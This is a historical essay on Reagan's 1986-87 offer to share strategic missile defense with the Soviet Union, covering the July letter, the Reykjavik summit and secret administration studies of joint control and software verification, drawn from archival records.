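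On 25 June Reagan met Weinberger and Poindexter to work on a draft letter to Gorbachev. Nobody seems to have kept minutes. Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff showed Nitze the resulting draft but had orders not to leave him a copy, Nitze told Shultz in his *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. Linhard said that the latest changes had come more from Reagan than from Weinberger.

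Nitze objected that the draft set no standard for the tests it allowed, and that nobody had worked out what observing them would involve. He doubted that the United States wanted to give the Soviets an unlimited right to watch its laboratories. He also thought the draft looked like an ultimatum, under which Washington would denounce the ABM Treaty in seven years if Moscow had not agreed to abolish ballistic missiles. He asked how the United States could propose abolition without first getting agreement from Britain, France and China, which had their own missiles. Linhard hoped that analysis by the agencies would bring out these problems in time for a "more sensible" letter.

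### The terms of the letter

Reagan sent the letter on 25 July. The White House announced that it had gone but would not comment on its contents. Officials restated the terms in September in Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, which guided American negotiators. Reagan proposed three steps:

1. Through 1991, both sides would limit themselves to the research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted, to find out whether advanced defenses were feasible. Each could observe the other's feasibility tests under agreed procedures.
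2. The two countries would sign a treaty now to cover what came next. If either decided after 1991 to deploy an advanced defense, it would have to share the benefits with the other, but only if both agreed to eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles. Once one side had offered a plan for sharing and elimination, they would negotiate the details for at most two years.
3. If they had not agreed by then, either side could deploy on its own after giving six months' notice.

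Reagan also offered to discuss further assurances against placing weapons of mass destruction in space, which addressed a fear Gorbachev had raised at Geneva. The whole offer depended on an early start to deep cuts in offensive weapons. Reagan made the terms public in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, where he described the duty to share more modestly. The side that wanted to deploy "would be obliged to offer a plan" for sharing and for eliminating missiles, according to the transcript from the Reagan Library (1986).

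The written offer was more serious than anything Reagan had said at Geneva, because it included dates and a procedure and, as a treaty, would have bound his successors. But it was weaker than the administration's June position in two ways. Under the June guidance, each side would share "its ABM system", while in the letter Reagan offered to share "the benefits", which might mean much less. Officials had not yet chosen a method of sharing, and the question was still under interagency study. Reagan had also said on 12 June that there would be no deployment until both sides had eliminated their ballistic missiles. Under the letter, the United States could deploy a shield two and a half years after offering a plan, while keeping all its remaining ballistic missiles.

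Seven weeks after sending the letter, the administration was still arguing about what it meant. Weinberger believed that Reagan had proposed a single treaty covering everything. Others thought he had proposed an agreement containing a treaty that would take effect only when one side decided to deploy defenses after 1991 and offered a plan. Poindexter feared that Weinberger's version would produce headlines saying the president wanted to scrap the ABM Treaty at once. Weinberger also asked for a fuller explanation of the plan for eliminating missiles, and Poindexter agreed that somebody should write one. Neither half of the plan that the treaty would require a country to offer existed yet.

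The officials disagreed about testing too. Nitze thought both sides should stay within the ABM Treaty throughout the two years of negotiation. Everyone else wanted to use that period for development work that the treaty forbade, and Poindexter approved guidance on Reagan's behalf that reflected their view. The guidance also left the administration free to use its broad reading of the treaty, although the program did not yet rely on it. The Soviets, who rejected that reading, could not be sure what the first step would stop the Americans from doing.

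### Who would give up what

The terms applied equally to both countries, but American officials expected to have the better technology. The table covers the case in which the United States was the first to want to deploy and acted as early as the letter allowed.

| Stage | Earliest date | What the United States would do | What the Soviet Union would do | What the Soviet Union would hold if the process stopped there |
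|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | To the end of 1991 | Stay within the ABM Treaty, allow observers, begin cuts | The same | A smaller arsenal facing a smaller American one, and a view of some tests |
| Plan | January 1992 | Offer a plan for sharing and elimination | Study it | The plan |
| Negotiation | To January 1994 | Hold off deployment, but develop and test more freely | The same | What its observers had learned |
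| No agreement | July 1994 | Deploy alone | Deploy a defense of its own, if it had one | Its remaining missiles, and no share |
| Agreement | By January 1994 | Eliminate missiles, deploy and share, in an order still to settle | Eliminate missiles | Whatever it had received by the time the process stopped |

The United States would have given up very little in the early stages. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who had opposed many arms agreements, complained that a promise not to deploy for seven and a half years would turn SDI into a bargaining chip and demoralize its supporters in Congress. Peter Rodman argued with him by telephone and told Poindexter, in *Electronic Message From Peter Rodman of the National Security Council Staff*, that the United States had not delayed SDI at all. The period matched "the schedule we expect to be on anyway", he wrote, and might even be too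 short. Weinberger agreed with Rodman. When Shultz reminded a later NSPG meeting that the letter had already offered seven years without deployment, Weinberger replied that it "entailed no real cost to the SDI program", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

A few weeks before the letter, Reagan had heard from James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, that the ABM Treaty would constrain the program in the early 1990s even if the United States refused the stricter Soviet definitions. Abrahamson was answering a question from Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. Under the American guidance, the two-year negotiation would have relaxed the treaty's limits on development and testing at about the time they began to restrict SDI.

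The Soviet Union would have given up more. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date and let a country leave only in extraordinary circumstances. Under the letter, the United States could have deployed a nationwide defense without leaving the treaty or claiming such circumstances, as long as it offered a plan, waited two years and gave notice. The plan did not have to be acceptable to the other side, so a future administration that disliked sharing could have met its obligation by making a poor offer.

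American officials wanted a deadline because Reagan had promised to negotiate before deploying, but without giving Moscow a veto. If deployment had required Soviet consent, the Soviets could have blocked it forever by rejecting every plan, and Ikle expected them to prolong negotiations while secretly deploying defenses. The deadline protected the United States against these tactics but gave the Soviet Union no equivalent protection against an American plan made in bad faith.

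The cuts in offensive weapons made this worse. Reagan wanted both sides to start cutting at once, with a goal of 50 percent, but sharing would wait until at least 1992. Suppose that A and B have each cut from 5,000 warheads to 2,500 when the talks fail, and that A then deploys its 400-warhead shield alone. If a first strike by A still destroys 90 percent of B's warheads, B has 250 left, and the shield can stop them all. Before the cuts, B would have had 500 left, and 100 would have got through. If A had shared the shield, B would have 610 warheads left after the strike, and 210 would land.

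Reagan told the United Nations that deep cuts would be "additional insurance" that nobody could use SDI to support a first strike. That could be true if the cuts fell mainly on the accurate ballistic missiles best suited to a first strike, because the strike would then destroy less than 90 percent. It would certainly be true if all ballistic missiles were eliminated. The danger in the letter was that, in the years before then, the Soviet Union would have a smaller force, no missile defense to match the American one, and no remaining right to object. It would have been safest for the Soviet Union to refuse the cuts until it knew what would happen to the American defense.

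Even an agreed plan would not have settled Baker's question. If the Soviets scrapped their missiles and the United States then kept the defense to itself, the Americans would have had no ballistic missiles to launch from behind it. But they would still have had bombers and cruise missiles, and the defense would have made it hard for the Soviets to regain their position by rebuilding their missiles.

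### Gorbachev's reply

Gorbachev answered on 15 September, in a letter that his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, carried to the United States. Relations were poor. The Americans had arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations, for spying, and Moscow had then arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American reporter. Gorbachev complained about the American campaign over the affair before turning to arms control.

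Gorbachev said Reagan's proposal would let the ABM Treaty exist "for another 5 to 7 years" while work to destroy it went ahead, according to an unofficial translation published by the National Security Archive. In his view, the Americans were already declaring that they meant to deploy large-scale defenses afterward and so nullify the treaty. He called this "a bypass route to securing military superiority" and repeated his warning from Geneva that the Soviet Union would not help the United States put weapons into space and would do its utmost to make them futile.

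Gorbachev's summary left out both sharing and the elimination of ballistic missiles. It was one-sided, since it omitted everything Reagan had meant as reassurance, but it accurately described what the United States could do if the negotiations failed. Nitze had found the same ultimatum in the June draft.

In return Gorbachev proposed confining work on missile defense to laboratories and observing the ABM Treaty strictly for up to 15 years. If the Americans accepted, he was ready to agree without delay on significant cuts in strategic weapons. This would have protected the Soviet Union during the cuts, but it would have restricted SDI so heavily that the United States might never have had a defense to share. Abrahamson had told Reagan that the definitions Moscow was proposing that summer would prohibit even the laboratory simulations needed to give confidence that a space-based defense was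 feasible.

Gorbachev wrote that the negotiations would lead nowhere unless he and Reagan intervened personally. He suggested a quick meeting, perhaps for a single day, in Iceland or London, and they met in Reykjavik on 11 October.

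## The exchange at Reykjavik, October 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev met four times in two days at Hofdi House, with Shultz and Shevardnadze joining them for most of the talks. American officials wrote up each conversation afterwards in reported speech. The Soviet records are written as dialogue, and a Moscow journal published them in 1993. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) compared the two sets in *The Reykjavik File*, for the National Security Archive at George Washington University, and found differences in wording and detail but no direct contradictions.

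### Saturday morning

Gorbachev arrived with an offer to halve strategic weapons, including substantial cuts in the heavy missiles that worried Washington, and to remove all Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe without counting British and French forces. In return, he wanted both sides to commit to staying in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, then negotiate for three to five years about what should follow. During the ten years, each side could research and test space weapons only in laboratories.

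According to the White House record, Reagan replied with a version of his July offer. The two countries would sign a treaty now that would supersede the ABM Treaty. If either wanted to go beyond the old limits, it would test in front of the other's representatives. If the tests showed the system was practical, "we would be obligated to share it", and the two sides would have two years to negotiate the sharing and the elimination of ballistic missiles. He added that a treaty signed now would bind their successors, which was a better answer than he had given at Geneva, when Gorbachev asked why he should believe a promise about sharing if the two of them might not always be there.

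Reagan also made the offer sound safer than it was. He said he was proposing a treaty that would require eliminating ballistic missiles before anyone deployed SDI, so that a first strike would be impossible. But the July letter would have let either side deploy with its missiles still in place if the negotiations failed. Gorbachev had complained about this in his September reply, but he did not point out the discrepancy at Reykjavik. He said the Soviets had thought about the subject for a year and knew their attitude very well.

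### The milk factories

That afternoon Reagan read from a paper that Shultz's team had helped prepare between the sessions. According to the State Department, it addressed the two Soviet fears. One was that the United States might use the system to attack targets on the ground. Reagan said ballistic missiles were a quicker and surer way to do that. The other was that the United States might strike first and use its defense to stop the retaliation. He said the United States could not do this and did not want to, but that the worry had led him to propose eliminating ballistic missiles. "We are even prepared to share the benefits of strategic defense," he read, under a treaty signed now and "in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles".

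Gorbachev asked how they could abandon the ABM Treaty, "the only brake on very dangerous developments", just as they began deep cuts. Reagan then spoke more freely and expanded his offer. He wanted the whole world to have the defense, and he imagined that he and Gorbachev would invite other countries to join in getting rid of nuclear weapons. He also said the United States would not need ten years to develop it. He may have meant this as good news, but Gorbachev noted it, and it gave him another reason to want a ten-year limit.

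As the meeting broke up, Reagan said that since the Soviets claimed to have a better solution than SDI, perhaps both sides should go ahead, and if the Soviets did better, "they can give us theirs". Gorbachev answered that the Soviet solution would be different, not better, and that he was sorry to say he "could not take the President seriously" on sharing. He said the United States was unwilling to give the Soviets oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, or "even milk factories". Handing over its advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution", which he did not expect. He advised Reagan to be realistic.

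Reagan said he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev retorted that he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

Gorbachev was comparing the offer with American export controls, and his argument did not depend on Reagan lying. If the American government would not part with dairy equipment, it was unlikely to part with its best sensors and computers, whatever one president wanted. The comparison was imperfect, because the United States was refusing to sell such goods to a heavily armed rival but offering to share the defense with a country that would have scrapped its ballistic missiles. Reagan did not make this point and instead offered his own conviction, which would lose its force when he left office.

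Reagan's reply could have been written into the treaty as a ban on deploying missile defenses without sharing them. That would have bound his successors to do what he said he would do, but it would also have given Moscow the veto that officials had written the July letter to avoid.

Accounts of Gorbachev's remark differ in wording. The American note-taker, Tom Simons, wrote "milk factories", while Savranskaya and Blanton quote "milking machines", presumably from the Soviet record. The Gorbachev Foundation's *Октябрь 1986 года*, a chronicle of that month, quotes the end of the remark in Russian, which translates as "Let us be realists and pragmatists. It's more reliable that way." Simons wrote "It was better to be realistic. This was more reliable." Neither difference changes his point, but Gorbachev sounds a little friendlier in the Russian version, since he invites Reagan to be realistic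 with him.

### "Not of military concern"

Earlier that afternoon Gorbachev had said that SDI was at present "not of military concern to the Soviet Union". He said the Soviets did not fear a three-layer defense. The United States had money and could do things they could not, he said, so their answer would be "not symmetrical, but asymmetrical", and they would not build a strategic defense of their own. He said his difficulty was political, because he could not persuade the Soviet people and their allies to begin cutting missiles while the United States was destroying the ABM Treaty.

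Gorbachev had threatened something similar at Geneva. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, his scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat a missile defense easily and cheaply. If so, Reagan was offering him a share in a system he did not want and thought he could defeat.

Gorbachev was probably less relaxed about SDI than he claimed. On 4 October he had told the group preparing for the summit that without an agreement the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race beyond its strength and lose it, "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". The Gorbachev Foundation takes this from the diary of his aide Anatoly Chernyaev. Pavel Palazhchenko, one of his interpreters, remembered space defense as a "neuralgic point" for the Soviet side. Some Soviets feared that lasers in orbit could strike the ground, although Palazhchenko heard the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov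 say at Reykjavik that this would be extremely difficult and not worth the cost.

The claim may also have been true in 1986 but untrue under the agreement Gorbachev was seeking. A country with thousands of missiles can counter a shield well by adding warheads and decoys, but the agreement would have taken those missiles away. In the example of A and B, halving both arsenals was enough to let A's shield stop all of B's retaliation. A defense that Gorbachev could safely ignore at existing levels would have become more dangerous as the cuts proceeded, until both sides had no missiles left.

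### Sunday morning

Experts from both sides, led by Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, worked through the night. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the Soviet group, told the Americans that testing defenses while eliminating missiles would require "an exceptional level of trust", and that the Soviets could not accept it.

When the leaders met again, Reagan described the offer differently again, saying the United States had proposed a binding treaty to share any research that showed promise for defense, according to the State Department. He said it would do this "out of our own self-interest", because the technology would threaten no one if everyone had access to it.

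This was Reagan's best argument for the offer at Reykjavik. It gave the Soviets a reason to expect sharing that did not depend on American generosity, since people usually keep promises when it is in their interest. But he did not support it enough. Keeping the shield to itself would also have given the United States an advantage, so sharing would be in its interest only if the harm from Soviet fear of that advantage outweighed the advantage itself. Weinberger had already objected to sharing with a country that still had its missiles. Gorbachev did not respond to the argument and returned to the ABM Treaty.

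Later that morning Reagan came close to describing the problem himself. He said he thought Gorbachev believed that the United States was seeking an advantage out of hostility, and that there was no use in telling him he was wrong, because "it would only be the President's word". As evidence, Reagan said that the United States had proposed eliminating nuclear weapons nineteen times after the war, while it alone had them. Gorbachev's evidence from the day before was more modest, but it was more recent and concerned American technology, which Reagan was offering to share.

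Shultz tried to keep the idea under discussion by suggesting that negotiators explore a cooperative transition to strategic defenses. Gorbachev interrupted to say that the Soviets did not recognize the concept, that the United States intended to deploy SDI, and that the Soviets would not help make such an arrangement possible. He laughed and added that some people thought he was encouraging SDI to increase the American defense burden.

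By then Gorbachev had also accepted the American formula of 100 medium-range warheads in Soviet Asia, and he asked when the United States would start making concessions of its own. The session nearly ended the summit, but the leaders agreed to meet once more at three o'clock, after their foreign ministers had tried to find wording both sides could accept.

### The final proposals

Shultz gave Shevardnadze an American text early that afternoon. Gorbachev responded with a counterproposal that kept the American text's two five-year periods. The leaders argued over the two versions for an hour, then broke for another hour. Reagan returned with what he called his final effort, which borrowed much of the Soviet wording. The table shows each side's last version, as the State Department recorded it.

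| | Soviet proposal | American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Neither side withdraws for ten years, and both strictly observe it | The same |
| Work on missile defense during the ten years | No tests of space components in space; research and testing only in laboratories | Research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
| First five years, to the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | The same |
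| Next five years, to the end of 1996 | Eliminate the remaining strategic offensive arms | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate a mutually acceptable solution over the next several years | Either side may deploy defenses, unless the two agree otherwise |
| Sharing | No mention | No mention |

A treaty proposed in July would have made sharing missile defense an obligation, and on Saturday Reagan raised sharing in both sessions. On Sunday afternoon the Americans left it out of the one text that the two leaders might have agreed to on the spot. Reagan mentioned it once before the break, saying, "We will make it available to the Soviet side if it wants it." Neither country's record shows either leader referring to it after the break.

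The records do not show why the Americans left out the offer to share. They may have thought that sharing mattered less once the missiles were to be eliminated before anyone deployed a defense, or they may have dropped the offer because Gorbachev had shown no interest. He did not ask about it. When Reagan read the final American text, however, Gorbachev noticed at once that the word "laboratory" was missing and asked more than once whether the Americans had left it out on purpose. Reagan confirmed that they had.

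In another respect the American text gave the Soviet Union more than the July letter had. Neither side could deploy defenses for ten years, and by then all ballistic missiles were to be gone. These terms would have done more than sharing defenses to prevent a first strike. Shultz's first draft allowed defenses after ten years "with all offensive ballistic missiles eliminated". The final text was slightly looser and tied the right to deploy only to the date, so a side could have claimed it even if the cuts were running late.

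Gorbachev also objected that the American text would eliminate only ballistic missiles in the second period, leaving bombers in service. While they were discussing this, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. "We can do that," Gorbachev said, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Gorbachev then returned to the ABM Treaty.

### Why the talks broke on the laboratory

Both texts required the two sides to observe the ABM Treaty strictly, but the sides disagreed on what it allowed. The American wording would have let the administration adopt its broad reading of the treaty later and decide that tests in space were permitted. Gorbachev said that without the word "laboratory", one side could work wherever it liked "while pretending it is not violating the ABM Treaty". Reagan admitted the disagreement and wanted to leave it to the negotiators in Geneva. Research started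 in the laboratory, he said, "but then you must go outdoors".

The laboratory limit mattered more to Gorbachev than sharing because it applied to the years in which the Soviet Union would be disarming. In the Soviet record, *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (National Security Archive, 1986), he says that if the United States tested in space it would be "ready to deploy" by the end of the ten years, and that Moscow would call him a fool. If the work had stayed in the laboratory until 1996, the Americans would still have needed years of testing, and the Soviets would have had time to respond. The Soviets could also have hoped to detect a forbidden space test when it happened, whereas they would have discovered a broken promise to share only after the United States had the defense and they had given up their missiles.

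Reagan, by contrast, would lose nothing by sharing while he was president, but a laboratory limit would have hurt SDI at once. He had promised Americans that he would not give the program up, and he told Gorbachev that right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out". He also thought that Congress would not fund a program confined to laboratories, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *President Reagan Answers Questions about the Iceland Summit*. He asked Gorbachev to yield, as a personal favor, on what he called one word. Gorbachev said that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but that this was a matter of principle.

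Reagan's strongest argument was that Gorbachev would have nothing to fear, because once the missiles were gone, no one should mind "a defensive system against non-existent weapons". Gorbachev could have asked why the Americans then needed one so badly. Reagan's answer was that somebody might rebuild the missiles, either a madman in another country or the Soviet Union itself. But if the United States could rebuild too, and it alone had a shield, the Soviet Union would be in the position that sharing was supposed to prevent. Neither man brought up the offer to share at this point, when it would have been most relevant.

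The two sides may have been closer than they sounded. Gorbachev insisted that he needed the word "laboratory", but according to the Soviet record, almost his last offer was to sign "in two minutes" if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. This was a different demand, since it would have left the Americans free to test in the open air and on the ground. On 30 October the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed such a position. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that by then Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula for SDI research. That seems too strong, because a ban on tests in space would still have restricted a program that hoped to put weapons in orbit. But it would have allowed the outdoor work Reagan had asked for, and nobody discussed it as a separate compromise on 12 October.

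Savranskaya and Blanton also ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had simply "pocketed" the offer to share. They think the United States would have come under pressure to deliver, with overwhelming public support for the wider deal but a probable "firestorm of opposition" from the American military and foreign policy establishment. But Gorbachev could not have accepted sharing on its own, because the offer came with American freedom to test and deploy SDI, which he was refusing. He could have asked to see the plan for sharing, which American officials had not finished. The request might have forced them to decide what they were prepared to share, or shown that they could not agree.

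The two records end differently. In the American version Reagan stands up, the leaders gather their papers, and Gorbachev sends his regards to Nancy Reagan. In the Soviet version Reagan says, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway", and Gorbachev replies that he did everything he could, if not more.

### What the leaders told the public

Gorbachev spoke to the press about an hour later. He blamed Reagan for the failure and called him a virtual prisoner of the American "military-industrial complex", but he kept the Soviet concessions on the table and said, "We can work together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Concessions to Stay on Table, Gorbachev Says* (1986). The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Speech Blames U.S. for Cost of Arms Race* reported that he then accused the United States, in a televised speech, of wanting to "bleed the Soviet Union white economically" through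 an arms race. He had told his advisers much the same before the summit, and the accusation was consistent with his claim that SDI did not worry him militarily. On 22 October he went on television again to dispute the American account of who was to blame.

On the evening of 13 October, Reagan explained the offer to the American public more clearly than he had in Hofdi House (*Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev*, 1986). He said the Soviets would observe the tests, and if the program was practical, both sides would eliminate their offensive missiles, "and then we would share the benefits of advanced defenses". Baker had asked in June whether eliminating missiles or sharing defenses would come first, and Reagan now put eliminating missiles first.

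Reagan was less clear about what had happened to the offer. He accurately described the final American proposal, under which the United States could deploy defenses after ten years while "permitting the Soviets to do likewise". But letting a country build its own defense is very different from sharing one, and a viewer could easily have thought that Gorbachev had rejected a deal that included sharing. Reagan did not mention the milk factories, saying only that Gorbachev had been "registering opposition to SDI".

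Reagan also called SDI "America's insurance policy" against Soviet cheating. That description fits poorly with his offer to share it, since a shield the Soviets also had would be weaker insurance against them. He then asked how a defense of the United States could threaten the Soviet Union or anyone else, a question he had answered for Soviet journalists a year earlier.

Broadcasters asked Reagan the next day why he had refused the Soviet demand on the spot instead of promising to study it. "There wasn't any way that I was going to back away from SDI," he said. He and his officials spent several days presenting the summit as a success, and most Americans came to agree, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *President Reagan Discusses His Meetings With Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland*. Defense experts and NATO allies were astonished that he had been ready to give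 up nuclear deterrence without consulting them.

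## Secret American studies of how sharing could work, 1985 to 1987

On 17 December 1985, four weeks after the Geneva summit, White House science adviser George Keyworth sent Reagan a plan for sharing missile defense. Reagan had by then been talking about sharing for more than two and a half years without saying how it would work. Keyworth proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control the part of the defense in space. Moscow would then not have had to rely on a future American president for protection.

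Keyworth had worked on a paper about joint control that autumn with Herbert Meyer, a CIA official. In October Meyer sent it to William Casey, the CIA director, with a covering note published in the Office of the Historian's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*. Meyer wrote that they had considered adding a paragraph on "the technology of joint control" but decided it would "confuse and divert the reader". Their basic point, he said, was that "this is a political proposal".

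Officials from several agencies then looked at the technology and rejected the plan. Poindexter reported in *Interagency Study on Sharing Strategic Defense Benefits with the Soviets*, a memorandum of July 1986, that the group had found serious deficiencies. Depending on how the two countries carried it out, joint control could let the Soviets secretly keep the system from working as intended, or give them information they could use to develop countermeasures.

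Poindexter did not explain his reasoning, but it is fairly easy to reconstruct. A defense that attacks missiles while they are climbing has only a few minutes to act. If both governments had to consent before it fired, the one that had launched the missiles could refuse. Firing automatically would remove the need for consent, but controlling the defense would then mostly mean controlling its software. The Soviets could share that control only by learning how the software worked, and knowing how it picked targets would help them get past the defense.

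The Americans could have tampered with a joint system too, and probably more easily, since they would have built it. Poindexter did not mention this, though the Soviets would very likely have noticed it.

Keyworth was no longer there to argue for his plan. He had left the White House at the end of 1985, within two weeks of sending it, according to *Keyworth*, an article from the American Institute of Physics. Poindexter still credited him with starting the search. The group had identified a wide range of methods, from sharing research results to sharing the defense technology, and had drawn up criteria for judging them. Officials would continue to study ways to share control.

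### What a sharing plan had to satisfy

Poindexter sent Reagan ten criteria, five on strategy, four on technology and one on cost. A method of sharing would have to:

- fit the American "strategic concept", remain stable in a crisis and be verifiable;
- avoid reducing the security of allies or the strength of alliances;
- avoid harming American intelligence, including its sources and methods;
- leave the United States able to achieve effective defenses;
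- show credibly that the United States did not seek superiority or any other one-sided advantage;
- be consistent with American policy on technology transfer;
- give each side access to technological advances, where appropriate;
- be technically possible;
- be invulnerable to circumvention or countermeasures;
- add no more to the cost of the defense than the United States would gain from sharing.

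The strategic concept was a three-phase plan for shifting reliance from offensive weapons to defenses. Nitze had proposed it around the end of 1984, according to the historian James Graham Wilson, who compiled the State Department volume that contains many of these papers.

Each criterion is reasonable alone, but some conflict. The clearest conflict is between credibility and technology transfer policy, which was meant to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. Gorbachev would remind Reagan of that policy at Reykjavik with his remark about milk factories. If a sharing method complied with the policy, the Soviets would get only what the United States was already willing to let them have, and they would learn little from it about American intentions. Anything valuable enough to convince them would violate the policy.

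The administration was partly responsible for this conflict, since it could have changed its own export rules. In his list, Poindexter treated the president's promise, rather than the policy, as the thing to adjust.

Other conflicts were harder to avoid. Poindexter did not say who had to be able to verify the arrangement. If the Soviets verified it, they would want to see how the system detected missile launches, which was the sort of knowledge the intelligence criterion protected. Invulnerability was a demanding requirement even for a defense that the United States did not share.

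About a week after receiving this list, Reagan sent Gorbachev the July letter. His officials had rejected one way of sharing the benefits and had not yet found another.

### Reagan's international shield

The search continued in a study code-named Thresher Rain, open only to officials with special access. Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, explained in *Sharing the Benefits of Strategic Defense*, a February 1987 memorandum to Reagan, that the government had begun the study the previous summer to support the July letter. (Poindexter had resigned in November over the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal about secret arms sales to Iran.) The first phase covered broad options and the criteria for judging them. The second, still under way, dealt with the technical details of each option's costs, benefits and risks.

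Reagan meanwhile raised an idea of his own with the National Security Planning Group on 10 February 1987, a date that comes from folder titles at the Reagan Library. His advisers had come to discuss whether to offer the Soviets any new limits on SDI. According to the minutes from the Office of the Historian, Reagan recalled his offer at Reykjavik and then wondered about deploying "an international SDI", a defense against any ballistic missile, whoever had launched it.

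Reagan thought this would "take SDI out of the bargain". He reasoned that if everybody owned the shield, the Soviets would have no reason to demand its cancellation in exchange for cutting missiles, and the cuts could go ahead. The United States would proceed "with no restraints" under an agreement made in advance, and an international group would monitor its work. He also saw an advantage at home if the shield were international, saying "I would love to see Congress try to cut the funds".

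Weinberger said the idea would put the United States in a strong moral position. Then he asked whether the country would still go ahead if the Soviets did not agree, and not wait for them. "Hell no!" Reagan said. "We would press forward."

This answer left the Soviet Union in much the same position as the July letter had. If Moscow refused, the international shield would become an American one, perhaps shared with some friendly countries, and the Soviets would face the one-sided defense the plan was meant to prevent. Knowing that the shield would go up either way, they would have less reason to expect much say in how it was run.

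The idea also dropped a condition that Reagan had accepted in 1986, when Weinberger objected to sharing with a country that kept its missiles. The agreement on defense would now come before the reductions. Weinberger did not raise his objection again. He may have cared less about the terms of sharing after hearing that nothing would delay deployment, though he remarked that sharing "has always scared the pants off some".

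He also told the group that the Soviets had already scorned an offer of ten years without deployment "plus sharing". But the ten-year proposal Reagan read out on the last afternoon at Reykjavik did not mention sharing.

The others had doubts. Nitze expected the Soviets to try to control the international group by filling it with members they could influence. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that any association with the United Nations would make the plan "a real loser". He added that Europe still needed nuclear weapons to deter a conventional war and that a shield would not stop a bomb in a suitcase. Admiral Crowe said the idea would need a new order of negotiation and a whole new set of specifics. Edward Rowny, another arms control adviser, worried that the plan would look like a diversion from the talks under way. Shultz wanted it to be much more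 concrete before he judged it. Reagan answered Nitze only by repeating that the plan would take SDI out of the picture.

Carlucci promised that officials would study the idea thoroughly and noted that some were already working on something similar. A bracketed note in the minutes identifies that work as Thresher Rain.

### The notional system

Carlucci sent Reagan his memorandum within days, and began with what he understood the president to want. Reagan was prepared to share the benefits of any advanced American defense, or a significant part of it, with the Soviet Union and others. He hoped other countries could contribute to this "common defense". He would agree to international control of it, which went further than the monitoring group he had described at the meeting. He also wanted a specific proposal in the form of a treaty, which he would be willing to sign immediately.

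Carlucci sketched a system for officials to work from, with sensors and interceptors in space, like one Weinberger had described to Reagan in December. Weinberger had outlined a first phase of such a defense to senior advisers on 3 February. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), he wanted 60 orbiting "garages" full of kinetic-energy interceptors that could stop about 2,000 warheads while the missiles were still climbing. He hoped to deploy them in 1993 or 1994, but Shultz thought it would take longer.

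An international body would control these space-based weapons and make sure that they fired at every ballistic missile and ignored peaceful space launches. Each country would keep its own ground-based defenses, which attack warheads in the middle of their flight or as they come down.

A single shield that fires at every launch has an interesting property, which the example of A and B brings out. Suppose that the two countries have one international shield between them that can stop 400 warheads in all. If A strikes first, the shield uses up its interceptors on A's missiles. B is left with 860 warheads, and all 860 land on A because the shield is now empty. If each country had its own 400-warhead shield, only 460 would land. A shared shield therefore gives less help to whoever attacks first than a pair of equal national shields does. (Interceptors in orbit can reach only the missiles that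 take off beneath them, so some would be left to meet B's retaliation, and the true figure would lie between 460 and 860.)

The ground-based defenses would weaken this effect. If A alone had a good ground-based layer, it could stop what remained of B's retaliation. To escape damage entirely, A would have to stop between 460 and 860 warheads, compared with 500 if the two countries had shared nothing. In the worst case, sharing the space layer would hardly have improved B's position. Carlucci did not discuss how the national layers would compare.

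He also did not mention Britain and France, whose nuclear forces consisted mainly of ballistic missiles. A shield that fired at every missile would have stopped theirs too, along with any that the United States launched to defend Europe. This was difficult to reconcile with the criterion about allies, but exempting the allies' missiles would have made the shield a Western one again.

Carlucci thought sharing had a benefit beyond reassurance, because the Soviets would have less reason to attack the system in a crisis if they believed it protected them. That could help meet the White House's 1985 requirement that any future defense be able to survive attack.

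### Proving that nobody had rigged it

Carlucci thought the main disadvantage came from the need to make the offer credible. For international control to be genuine, the Soviets would need a way to assure themselves that the Americans had not rigged the system.

One way to check the shield was for countries to launch missiles and let it try to intercept them while the international body watched. Carlucci thought that such tests might, at least hypothetically, show that the system worked as promised. But a system can pass its tests and still behave differently in a war. If its builders had hidden an instruction to ignore missiles from certain American bases after a certain signal, no test without that signal would reveal it. Tests would also give the Soviets data on how the interceptors performed.

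To look for hidden instructions, the Soviets would have to examine the programs. Carlucci thought they would probably need access to the "computer programming and other command and control functions". They could then derive the data needed to develop countermeasures. The shield would also rely on the early-warning satellites that the United States planned for the 1990s, so the Soviets could learn a good deal about how the Americans detected missile launches.

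An attacker could use such knowledge against the shield. The shield had to tell a missile attack from a peaceful space launch, and an attacker who knew the rule it used might disguise an attack as a launch. An attacker who knew how many targets the shield could handle at once in one region might launch more than that number from there. Even if the Americans had no intention of cheating and the Soviets none of attacking, the Americans would have had good reason to worry about giving access and the Soviets good reason to want it. The same difficulty had defeated Keyworth's plan, and adding more countries did not remove it.

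A neutral body might have inspected the software and kept it from both governments. But the Soviets would have had to trust the inspectors' findings, and the Americans would have had to trust the inspectors to keep the software secret. Nitze already expected the Soviets to influence the members of any such body.

A more basic problem was that officials were trying to work out how to let the Soviets inspect software that nobody had yet written or quite knew how to write. At the meeting on 3 February, Crowe had called the software issue "very tough" and said that battle management, the task of directing the whole defense during an attack, might be the biggest challenge.

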